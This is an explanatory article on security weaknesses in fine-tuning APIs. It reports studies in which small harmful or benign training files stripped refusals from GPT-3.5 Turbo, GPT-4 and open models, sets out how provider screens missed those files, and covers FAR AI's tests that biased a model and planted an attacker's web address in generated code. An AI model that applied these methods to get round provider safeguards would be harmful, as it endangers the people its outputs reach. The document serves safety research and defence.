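# Security weaknesses in fine-tuning APIs: data validation, default settings and provider controls

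## How a fine-tuning service works and where harm can be checked

A fine-tuning service trains a provider's language model further on a customer's data and then hosts the result. The customer uploads a file of example conversations on a web page or through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). The provider runs the training on its own machines. The customer can then query the tuned model, which might write in the company's house style or sort insurance claims the way its staff do. OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo on 22 August 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023). Microsoft, Google and Mistral have sold similar services.

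The security problem arises because a customer's fine-tuning changes a model that the provider has already trained to refuse harmful requests. If fine-tuning weakens those refusals, the provider ends up hosting a model that answers requests its standard model would refuse. Whether the provider notices depends on what it checks and when during the job.

### What the training changes

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to turn a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts these weights. Refusal training does so with harmful requests paired with refusals, until a refusal becomes the likely continuation. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider first does this safety training and then runs supervised fine-tuning on data that customers submit. In supervised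 fine-tuning, every prompt in the data comes with the answer the customer wants.

Services often cut the cost of fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of extra numbers in pairs of thin matrices. Adding the product of each pair to one of the model's large matrices produces the tuned model.

With or without LoRA, the training works by lowering a single quantity, the training loss. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, it is

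$$\ell_\theta(x, y) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{l-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model assigns to the next token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probabilities to the answers in the file.

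Before training, a model might decline a particular harmful request 99 times in 100. If that request is not in the customer's file, the refusal rate is not part of the loss. The rate could drop to 10 in 100 without changing the loss, so minimizing the loss does not preserve it. If the file does contain harmful requests with compliant answers, training makes refusals to those requests less likely. Raising the probability of the compliant answer leaves less for the refusal, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one.

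Fine-tuning does not necessarily remove a model's refusals. Training starts from a model that already refuses some requests, and a short, gentle run may barely change that behavior. But nothing in the training objective preserves refusals, so experiments are needed to measure how much they decline. The same loss also teaches refusals if the file contains them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* warns that if 60% of the answers in the file decline when only 5% should, the tuned model will probably refuse too much.

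The weights change in small moves, and each move is a gradient step. The gradient records, for every weight, how the loss would respond to a slight change in that weight, and the step shifts all the trainable weights in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla \ell_{\theta_t}(x_i, y_i)$$

The learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of the shift. The batch size, $B$, is the number of examples used in one step. An epoch is one full pass through the file, so 100 examples at a batch size of 10 make ten gradient steps per epoch, or thirty over three epochs. Nguyen and colleagues write the sum in two parts, one for benign examples and one for harmful ones, to show that the standard update makes no distinction between them, so any distinction has to be made elsewhere in the service.

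### One job from upload to use

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists three places where providers and researchers have checked for harm: the training data, the tuned model, and the conversations people later have with it. This section follows one job through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the best documented one, to show what can be checked at each place.

**Upload.** The customer writes or collects the examples, and so controls nearly everything at this stage. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* specifies a file of at least ten lines in JSONL, a format with one self-contained record per line. The customer also names a base model, which may itself come from an earlier fine-tuning job, and can choose a training method, with supervised fine-tuning as the default. An optional marker on each of the assistant's messages sets whether the model trains on that message or only uses it as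 context. The provider now has the complete file and knows which account sent it, but not where the examples came from or how the customer intends to use the resulting model.

**Format validation.** OpenAI's system then checks that the file has the right structure, but doesn't assess what the text means. OpenAI's notebook *Data preparation and analysis for chat model fine-tuning* lets customers run such checks themselves before uploading. Its seven checks require each line to be a proper record with a list of messages; each message to have a role and some content, no unknown fields, a recognised role, and content in the form of text; and each conversation to include at least one message from the assistant. The notebook also counts tokens, since the service truncates examples that exceed the length limit (16,385 tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo when OpenAI wrote the notebook).

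Format validation checks the structure of a training file, so it can pass a file whose content is harmful. For example, one ten-line file might contain shoppers' questions about a delivery with courteous replies, while another contains ten requests for help with something dangerous, each with a reply that provides it. If both files have the same fields in the same order, both pass. A third file with the same dangerous requests, each firmly refused, would also pass, although its effect on the model should be close to the opposite of the second file's.

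**Data screening.** To tell those files apart, a provider has to check their content, and this is its first chance to stop harm, before it spends any computing time on training. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, describes two such screens, a general classifier for harmful text and a system built on GPT-4. The main strength of screening is that the provider can see all the text, but it has to judge each answer together with its request. A screen that looked only at the requests would reject the file of refusals, along with data from any firm training a model to recognise hate speech. Screening can also find only harm that is visible in the text. If benign data can weaken refusals too, as the loss formula permits, even a perfect screen for harmful content would let some damaging files through.

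**Training.** The customer can set the number of epochs, the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate, and can cancel, pause or resume the job. At the end of each epoch OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a usable copy of the model at that point, and keeps the last three. According to OpenAI's *Jobs*, each checkpoint comes with the loss and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly, on both the training file and any held-out examples the customer supplied. These measure how well the model has learnt the customer's material, so a job that is removing the model's refusals can still show a normal loss curve. The provider fully controls the training procedure, though, and could add its own refusal examples or give suspicious customer examples less weight.

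**Post-training evaluation.** After training, the provider can send test requests to the tuned model and check its responses. OpenAI does this and blocks models that fail too many tests. Unlike data screening, this check measures the model's behaviour directly, whatever the data looked like. However, the provider can test only a limited set of requests chosen in advance, while the customer will use the model with instructions and users the provider has never seen. Although the customer has no control over the test, it can change its data and train again.

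**Deployment.** The tuned model gets an identifier, which the customer uses in requests just like the name of a standard model. The weights stay on the provider's machines. This matters for security because the provider can still withdraw the model, which it could not do with an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and alter). The customer decides which product the model goes into, what standing instructions it receives, and who can use it.

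**Monitoring of use.** Once the tuned model is in use, the provider can see its traffic. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Monitoring is the only check that deals with real requests, but it comes last, so someone may already have a harmful answer by the time it appears in a log, unless a filter blocked it. With OpenAI's approval, some customers can also have their content excluded from the logs, and they then take on responsibility for their own users' conduct. This exemption covers ordinary conversations with a model but not fine-tuning files and job records, which OpenAI stores until the customer deletes them. For these customers, OpenAI may therefore have a better record of the tuned model's training data than of its outputs.

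### Who the customer is

A provider looking at a damaging file would like to know how it came about, and there are at least three possibilities.

One type of customer wants to remove a model's refusals. This customer chooses or writes training examples for that purpose and will try again if a job fails. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, describes a test in which researchers took this role and trained models on openly harmful examples "as an adversary might".

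A second kind of customer weakens the model's refusals by accident. Nguyen and colleagues include this case in their threat model, in which a user may add harmful data "intentionally or unintentionally". A company might train on years of old support conversations without reading them all, and some may contain answers that no provider would want a model to learn. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when all of the company's data is harmless.

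In the remaining case, someone else has tampered with the customer's data, which security researchers call data poisoning. Most companies get some of their examples from contractors, public collections, websites or their own users, and anyone who supplies or handles the data can add a few malicious lines. The customer is a victim here, and may well release the tuned model to the public without suspecting anything.

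A careless customer, a customer with poisoned data and a deliberate attacker could all upload the same file. A check on data or behaviour works equally well against all three because it doesn't depend on motive, but what the provider should do next differs. In Microsoft's service, a job that fails data screening returns a message listing the categories of harm found in the file. That message helps the first two customers repair the file, but it also gives useful feedback to someone probing the screen. Checks on who the customer is may deter a deliberate attacker but do nothing about an honest company with bad data.

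### What happens when the customer changes nothing

Many customers never touch the settings, so much of a service's safety depends on its defaults. Three different things go by that name.

In OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the training settings for epochs, batch size and learning-rate multiplier default to "auto", but customers can choose from 1 to 50 epochs and a batch size from 1 to 256. OpenAI recommends leaving the settings alone at first and says that it picks values based on the size of the dataset. The notebook for GPT-3.5 Turbo gives an idea of how. It aims for three epochs, but for very small files it raises the number until the model has seen about 100 examples in total, counting repeats, with a maximum of 25 epochs. A file of 1,000 lines gets three epochs, and a file with the minimum of ten lines gets ten. If OpenAI's servers followed the same rule, the default would have trained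 the model on each example in the ten-line file more than three times as often as on each example in the larger one. Such a default is meant to make small jobs work, but it also helps customers who train on small harmful datasets.

Default settings also determine whether content filters screen the training file or the tuned model's traffic, and how severe content must be before a filter acts. Microsoft's data screening, for instance, fails a job only when it finds harmful content above a specified severity level. A filter that customers must switch on will mostly protect those who were already careful, so it guards less against careless or hostile customers than one that is on for everyone.

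Providers also decide who can start a job without approval. The self-serve fine-tuning that OpenAI launched in 2023 let developers submit a file and train a model without case-by-case approval from staff, though OpenAI has since closed job creation to new customers. Price was not much of a barrier either. OpenAI put the cost of training on a 100,000-token file for three epochs at $2.40 in its launch announcement.

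## Tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023

Less than two months after OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a team from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford had used it to remove most of the model's refusals. Two other groups had weakened GPT-4's safeguards by the end of 2023. All three groups reported a version of the harmfulness rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. But they used different requests and different rules for what counts as an answer, so a rate of 89% in one study and 95% in another does not mean that the second model's safeguards were easier to remove.

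### Ten examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first uploaded training files of 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied. OpenAI's service did the training. The team could change only the number of epochs, which it set to five.

The ten-example job cost less than $0.20, not counting the time the researchers spent choosing and checking the examples. This is consistent with the training price of $0.008 per 1,000 tokens given in International Business Times' *OpenAI introduces fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo model*. At that price, $0.20 buys 25,000 tokens, enough for five passes through ten examples of 500 tokens each.

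The team measured the effect with 330 test requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy prohibited, ranging from malware and fraud to political campaigning and tailored financial advice. They left out a few other prohibited uses, including tailored legal advice, because the standard models already mostly complied with those requests. The test requests did not overlap with the training files, so merely memorising its ten examples would not have helped a model on the test.

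GPT-4 did the marking. For each answer it received the usage policy, the original request and a rubric running from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model does exactly what the user asked, in clear breach of the policy). Only a 5 counted towards the harmfulness rate, so hedged or half-useful answers did not raise it. The team ran the same test on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, in its smallest chat version, and measured these rates:

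| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% | 87.0% | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (benign) | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

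The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt. The researchers kept each prompt the same before and after training, so it cannot explain the change within a row.

The first ten examples caused nearly all of the increase in GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses. Using 100 examples instead of ten raised the rate by only three percentage points, or ten requests out of 330. The dip at 50 examples amounts to six requests, too few to need an explanation.

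Llama 2 was slightly more resistant, needing 50 examples to reach 80%. The researchers trained it on their own machines, so they knew that the smallest file, ten examples in a single batch repeated for five epochs, involved five gradient steps. Those steps took the model from fully complying with one request in 330 to complying with half of them. The two models differ in size and training settings, so the results don't fairly compare OpenAI's refusal training with Meta's. Still, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals survived fine-tuning no better than Llama 2's, even though OpenAI kept its model's weights private and anyone could download Llama 2.

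A small dataset without overtly harmful content also removed most of both models' refusals.

### Losses from ordinary data

The benign rows of the table are in some ways more awkward for a provider because they involve no attacker. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, which a company might use to make a model better at following directions. LLaVA-Instruct is a similar collection for questions about images. Qi and colleagues trained for one epoch on each dataset and used the officially recommended settings for Llama 2. The models refused less often in all five comparisons.

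The declines in safety were much smaller than those from harmful data. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo fully complied with fewer than a third of the harmful requests. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the declines larger.

Safety also declined more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and with every benign dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, though they tested neither: refusal training may have covered these categories less thoroughly, or the pre-training data may have been unbalanced. A company that checks its tuned model with a few violent or hateful requests could easily miss the decline, because safety declined least in those categories.

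### How far to trust the scoring

Using one language model to grade another's answers is a clear weakness, so the team compared GPT-4's scores with human ones. Four authors scored 500 answers. They discussed their disagreements on the first 100 and used the other 400 for the comparison. Agreement on the five-point scale was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.79 when they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful, with the cut at a score of 3.

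That's reassuring, though the higher figure doesn't apply directly to the rates in the table, which count only answers with a score of 5. The human markers were also among the study's authors. But only an enormous marking error could account for the whole rise from 1.8% to 88.8%. A smaller error could account for the benign results.

The team also tested the models on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions. A much cruder scoring method searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as harmful. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.4% to 85.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0% to 95.6% for Llama 2. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it from 0.8% to 20.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0% to 5.2% for Llama 2.

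Fine-tuning on harmful data raised the harmfulness rate a lot on both tests. Benign data also raised it on both, but by amounts that varied a lot. For Llama 2 trained on Alpaca, the harmfulness rate was three times as high on one test as on the other. Any single percentage for how much benign fine-tuning reduces safety therefore depends on the choice of test requests and the scoring rule.

### 340 examples on GPT-4

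In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (November 2023), Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, the stronger model, also had sturdier refusals, as one might reasonably have hoped. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common form of refusal training that penalises a model for harmful outputs.

The training file contained 340 harmful requests with compliant answers, totaling 87,743 tokens. A weaker open-weight model, a version of Llama 2 without its refusals, wrote the answers. The test used 59 separate requests. Both the training and test requests came from AdvBench and a set that student assistants wrote after reading OpenAI's usage policy, with the test requests drawn at random.

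One author generated the answers, and another labelled them without knowing which model had produced each one. The attack counted as successful if the answer was fully harmful, or if it gave the requested help but also discouraged the user. This standard is looser than that of Qi and colleagues, who counted only full compliance.

By that standard, GPT-4 answered 4 of the 59 requests (6.8%) before fine-tuning and 56 (94.9%) after. The four it answered before fine-tuning were mild: requests for an article promoting gambling, tax advice, and emails for a multi-level marketing scheme and for payday loans. Zhan and colleagues thought it unclear whether three of these broke the rules.

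With 56 successes in 59 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate on similar requests is roughly 86% to 98%. A bigger limitation than the sample size is that the training and test requests came from the same pool. When the researchers wrote 16 harder requests on more dangerous subjects, the tuned model answered ten immediately. It initially refused the other six but answered them after further conversation, while standard GPT-4 kept refusing. Direct requests on unfamiliar subjects therefore succeeded less often than those in the 59-request test.

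In a test described in an appendix, the team trained GPT-4 on random subsets of the 340 examples, and about 30 were enough to bring the rate close to 100%. The model trained on the smallest subset gave more partly harmful answers, though, in which it helped with the plan while advising against it.

Zhan and colleagues put the total cost at under $245. About $180 of that covers writing the requests, generating the answers and sorting them. The training itself accounts for only $63.18, and even that figure is hypothetical, because OpenAI had no public price for fine-tuning GPT-4. The team took the GPT-3.5 Turbo price and multiplied it by 30, the ratio between the two models' prices for ordinary use. (They print the GPT-3.5 Turbo price as $0.080 per 1,000 tokens, ten times the figure in International Business Times, but their totals fit the lower price over three epochs, so this looks like a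 misprint.)

The 20-cent and $245 figures differ mostly because the teams counted different expenses. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 340 examples would have cost $2.10. In both studies, computing was cheap and human time cost more.

### What the tuned models could still do

A model that answers everything is of little use to an attacker if tuning has badly damaged its abilities, so Zhan and colleagues ran their tuned GPT-4 on several standard benchmarks. Its score fell from 82.0% to 81.3% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 53.3% to 51.4% on AGIEval, another set of exam questions, and from 37% to 35% on gsm-8k, a set of arithmetic word problems. The largest fall was three points, on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading. The tuned model remained well ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo on these four tests.

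Qi and colleagues found a slightly larger loss of general ability in GPT-3.5 Turbo. On MT-Bench, which rates general conversation from 1 to 10, the standard model scored 8.00 and the model trained on 100 harmful examples scored 7.46. The model trained on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, lost fewer of its refusals but scored only 6.68. Qi and colleagues were not surprised by the lower score, since OpenAI had already trained the model on better instructions than Alpaca contains.

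Fine-tuning can change a model's refusals without changing its usefulness, which is awkward for the provider. In these tests, a company that checked only its tuned model's performance on ordinary work could have wrongly concluded that nothing had changed.

### FAR AI's 15 and 100 examples

The third study came in December from FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) reported that 15 harmful examples or 100 benign ones could "remove core safeguards from GPT-4". The two numbers come from different experiments that measured different things.

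In the misinformation test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on negative answers about Hillary Clinton and then asked it further questions about her. They reported that 15 examples were enough to bias the model significantly, though the sample answer they published came from a model trained on 60. They got similar results with Donald Trump. This is worrying because a customer could advertise such a model as an impartial source of political information. But it shows a bias on one subject, not whether the model would still refuse to help with a crime.

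To test whether benign examples weaken refusals, the researchers trained both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets that looked safe, then gave the tuned models harmful requests from AdvBench. *We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (2023), a plainer account of the same work, describes a GPT-4 model that answered 81% of the requests they tried. That model had gone through two rounds of benign training, one on text like that used in a model's initial training and one on instructions, so the 81% should not be read as the rate for 100 examples. Some requests also had to be reworded, so the training may not account for the whole figure. The datasets and test conditions differ too much for a direct comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but these results don't support the idea that a stronger model would be unaffected by benign data.

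FAR AI ran two more fine-tuning tests, both small. In the first, a coding assistant trained on 35 examples put an attacker's web address into its code in two of three test questions. This shows that it can happen, but three questions are too few to estimate how often. In the second, GPT-4 was trained on ten examples of people's email addresses and then gave the correct address for at least ten of 20 AI researchers who were not in the training data.

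The misinformation and coding cases differ from the rest because the victim is the person using the tuned model. A user can make an innocent request, such as asking for help with a download script, and receive code that contains the wrong address. A safety test made up of harmful requests would not detect this, because the model could refuse all of them and still give harmful answers to innocent requests.

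### Access, screening and OpenAI's response

At the time, self-serve customers could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo but not GPT-4. According to Klu (2025), a software vendor, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 fine-tuning would be an experimental programme to which active users of GPT-3.5 fine-tuning could apply. Zhan and colleagues worked with OpenAI as part of a red-teaming effort, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Their result shows what a customer could do with GPT-4 once OpenAI had granted access, which most people did not have in late 2023.

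As customers of the fine-tuning service, Qi and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues could choose only their training data and the number of epochs. Restricting the other settings did not help much, because the data alone was enough to weaken the models' safeguards.

OpenAI screened uploaded fine-tuning files with its moderation classifier and a system built on GPT-4, but as far as Qi and colleagues could tell, neither flagged their openly harmful examples. When they checked the 100-example file themselves, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. The GPT-4 judge they had built for scoring gave all 100 examples the highest possible harmfulness score.

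The judge flagged all 100 harmful examples, so the technology of 2023 could recognise this file as harmful. Qi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had set its own screen to reject data less readily. A company might do that to avoid turning away honest customers, and the test did not measure how many harmless files the same judge would have rejected. Content screening could not have helped with the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, which contained nothing harmful to detect.

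Qi and colleagues sent OpenAI their results before publication. They warned readers that OpenAI might introduce new safeguards in response, which would make the study harder to repeat. They also kept their 330 test requests private. Zhan and colleagues disclosed their findings to OpenAI too, and OpenAI put in place what their paper calls "a set of mitigations". When they ran their method again, OpenAI's service rejected some harmful prompts but still accepted their original training examples.

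The record of disclosure is thinner for FAR AI, whose public summary does not mention reporting the results to OpenAI before publication.

### From a harmful answer to actual harm

A tuned model that answers 90% of harmful requests is dangerous only if its answers are correct, are specific enough to act on, and give the person something they could not easily have found without the model. The harmfulness rate does not measure any of these conditions.

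The evidence on whether the answers were correct is mixed. Qi and colleagues used a rubric that gives high scores to answers that carry out the request, so a vague reply should not earn a 5. They also read many of the outputs and found some realistic, including working links to explicit websites. But the GPT-4 judge saw only the policy, the request and the answer. It could not run code or test instructions in a laboratory, so confidently written instructions with an error that made them fail could still have scored 5.

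Fine-tuning that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals did not make it reliable on legal questions, one of the few areas where the team could compare a tuned model's answers with known facts. When asked for court cases on a point of copyright law, the model trained on 100 harmful examples listed real ones, while the standard model made up hypothetical cases. On a benchmark task that requires the correct legal citation, the tuned model scored 7.5% and the standard model 3.8%. The tuned model did worse on a yes-or-no task about legal causation, scoring 59.8% compared with the standard model's 70.9%.

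Zhan and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained useful information for the malicious request, but a single author judged the answers, on subjects ranging from weapons to tax. They also tested the tuned model on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and scored only how informative its answers were, explaining that "we expect our models to not be truthful". That is a fair choice for a study of refusals, but it means the high score of 99.6% is not evidence of accuracy.

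FAR AI's email test has the clearest standard of correctness, because an address is either right or wrong. At least half of the addresses were right, and some could not easily be guessed from the person's name. But researchers often print their addresses on their papers, so someone with a search engine might have done at least as well.

None of the three studies made that comparison with a search engine. To make it, researchers would need to give one group a tuned model and another ordinary web access, set both the same task, and have specialists judge the results. Qi and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They call their assessment of harm "somewhat conceptual" and leave the harm's realism, practicality and size to later work with experts in each field.

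In the GPT-4 study, a free open-weight model wrote all 340 training answers, so anyone wanting that sort of help could have used the open model and skipped the fine-tuning. GPT-4 might still give better answers to harder requests. Zhan and colleagues make this argument, and report that the tuned model gave detailed instructions on a weapons question that open models struggled with. If expert review confirmed that result, it would be much stronger evidence of danger than the 94.9% figure, but they do not report such a review.

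A search engine is the wrong comparison for some kinds of harm. Someone writing scam emails already knows what a scam is and wants a thousand fluent messages, each adapted to its recipient, which a search engine won't write. The same is true of someone who wants abuse aimed at a particular person, or a chatbot that subtly disparages a politician. In these cases, answering the request comes close to helping do harm, because the text can be used directly. Weapons and dangerous chemistry require much more than text, and the 2023 studies do not show that a model's answers would help someone do harm with them. A harmfulness rate averaged over both kinds of request does not reflect this difference.

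### How much carries over to newer models

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are old models, so their rates should not be read as estimates for current ones. Each rate applies only to one version of a model and the filter the provider was running at the time. By the time Zhan and colleagues reran their method, OpenAI's service had begun to reject some harmful prompts. Newer models have also had different refusal training, which may hold up better or worse.

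The underlying weakness is less specific to 2023 than the test results are. Supervised fine-tuning still minimises a loss that includes nothing to protect refusals unless the provider adds it. Researchers later produced harmful behaviour in GPT-4o by training it on insecure code. It is therefore reasonable to expect that an unprotected service could weaken a newer model's safeguards too, though this evidence doesn't show by how much.

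The 2023 findings about answer quality also don't apply directly to more capable models. Without refusals, GPT-3.5 Turbo was still limited by what it knew, and it had a poor grasp of legal citations. A more capable model that lost the same share of its refusals could give better answers to the same requests, so the same harmfulness rate could mean considerably more harm.

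## Why a few examples are enough

Developers put a lot of work into refusal training, but in 2023, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, removed most of its effect. The most likely explanation is that refusal training changes much less of a model than its results suggest. It mainly changes how an answer begins, and leaves the knowledge needed to give a harmful answer in the weights.

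### The opening words of a refusal

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues studied Llama 2 and Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. Each has a base version, which has only been through pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, and a chat version, which has also been trained to refuse harmful requests. On the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 tests, Llama's chat version began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's began 96.7% with "I am unable".

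The base version of Llama complied with 68.6% of the requests, and the base version of Gemma with 85.4%. But when the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal and let the base model finish the answer, those rates fell to between 1% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Nobody had trained the base models to refuse, but in ordinary text, people who apologise and say they can't help rarely go on to help.

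A developer could therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely. To see whether refusal training had done this, the team took a set of harmful answers and compared the two versions' predictions at each token, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_v p_{\text{chat}}(v) \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$, and $D$ is zero when the two versions' predictions are identical. $D$ was large for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller for later tokens, where the chat version's predictions were close to those of a model with no refusal training. The chat versions continued a harmful answer more than half the time once it had started.

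### A toy example

Suppose a model can open its reply to a harmful request in only two ways, with "Sure" or with "Sorry", and that "Sorry" always leads to a refusal. The probability of a harmful answer is then

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{"Sure"}) \times P(\text{harmful rest} \mid \text{"Sure"})$$

The first three rows below follow one model through its training. The last row shows a model that received the same fine-tuning, but whose refusal training also covered the rest of the answer. All the numbers are invented.

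| Model | "Sure" | Harmful rest after "Sure" | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| After shallow refusal training | 1% | 95% | about 1% |
| After brief fine-tuning | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
| Deeper refusal training, then the same fine-tuning | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

Shallow refusal training cuts harmful answers from 76% to about 1%, but an answer that starts with "Sure" still turns harmful 95% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore only has to raise the probability of starting with "Sure" to bring harmful answers back.

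The training loss also concentrates the change on the probability of the response's first token. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient pushes the token's score up in proportion to $1 - p$. If a training example starts with "Sure" and the model gives that token a 1% probability, the push is 0.99. A later token that the model already predicts with 95% probability gets a push of 0.05, about a twentieth as much.

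Llama 2 behaved much like the toy model, even though real answers have many possible openings. When Qi and colleagues trained its chat version on 100 harmful examples, the loss and gradient were largest at the first few tokens. The harmfulness rate was 1.5% at the start, 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

A similar effect may explain part of the damage from benign data. Chat models often begin a helpful answer with a pleasantry, while many training files go straight to the answer, so the first tokens again produce large gradients. After ten steps on a dataset of database queries, Llama 2's harmfulness rate was already 13.6%, and it had risen only to 14.9% after more than 600. On a dataset of conversation summaries, it reached 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% at the end. The team hypothesizes that these early updates also change how the model begins refusals.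 The timing is consistent with that explanation, but they did not isolate the cause.

### Why refusal training is shallow

People who write training examples either put the refusal at the start or don't include one, so training data rarely contains a refusal that begins halfway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because it scores answers the model produces, and a model that nearly always opens with an apology rarely produces harmful text to penalize.

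Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that the later tokens of a refusal contribute little to the gradient because a base model already predicts them fairly well after "I cannot". Their proof assumes that these later predictions are almost certain. In their measurements on two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions but settled at around 0.5, which supports a weaker version of the claim. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason why the gradient comes mainly from the early tokens. These tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss.

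Refusal training does not have to be this shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow in this way, but it also presents a model trained to assess a request before committing to an answer. That model differs from its untrained counterpart over a longer stretch of text. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did between tokens 20 and 100, averaged over three models.

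Shallowness does not seem to be the whole explanation, because deeper refusal training only partly protects a model from harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal after a harmful start. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples then raised its harmfulness rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the ordinary chat version. After fine-tuning on the conversation summaries, the rate was 2.1% instead of 23.4%. Depth seems to matter a lot for accidental damage, but it still leaves the model vulnerable to deliberate harmful training. Providers can also use methods based on the shallowness explanation to constrain the customer's training directly.

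### A small part of the model's internal activity

Other researchers have looked for refusal inside the model rather than in its words. While a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and a pattern across that list is called a direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that refusal in the chat models it tested depended on one such direction. Adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests, and removing it stopped them from refusing most harmful ones.

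Refusal probably involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and found a different direction for each, though the directions shared a common core. Whether refusal depends on one direction or several, a small change in the right place can have a large effect on it, which makes it less surprising that a short training run can do so.

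### From five examples to 100

If refusal depends on a small part of a model, a provider might hope to protect that part and let customers train the rest. In October 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues tested this idea in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, and also measured how many harmful examples it takes to remove refusals. They trained six open-weight chat models from four families on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples. They ran each combination of model and number of examples three times with different random seeds, which changed the choice and order of the examples and the starting values of the added weights. The training and test requests came from different collections.

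The team counted a run as successful if the tuned model refused no more than 20% of the harmful test requests. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three.

| Model | 5 examples | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
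| OLMo 2 7B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The six models come from four families, because Tulu is built on Llama. Seven of 18 runs succeeded with five examples, 11 with ten, and all 18 with 25 or more. The results with five and ten examples are fragile, since in a separate set of runs on OLMo 2 13B, no run with either number succeeded.

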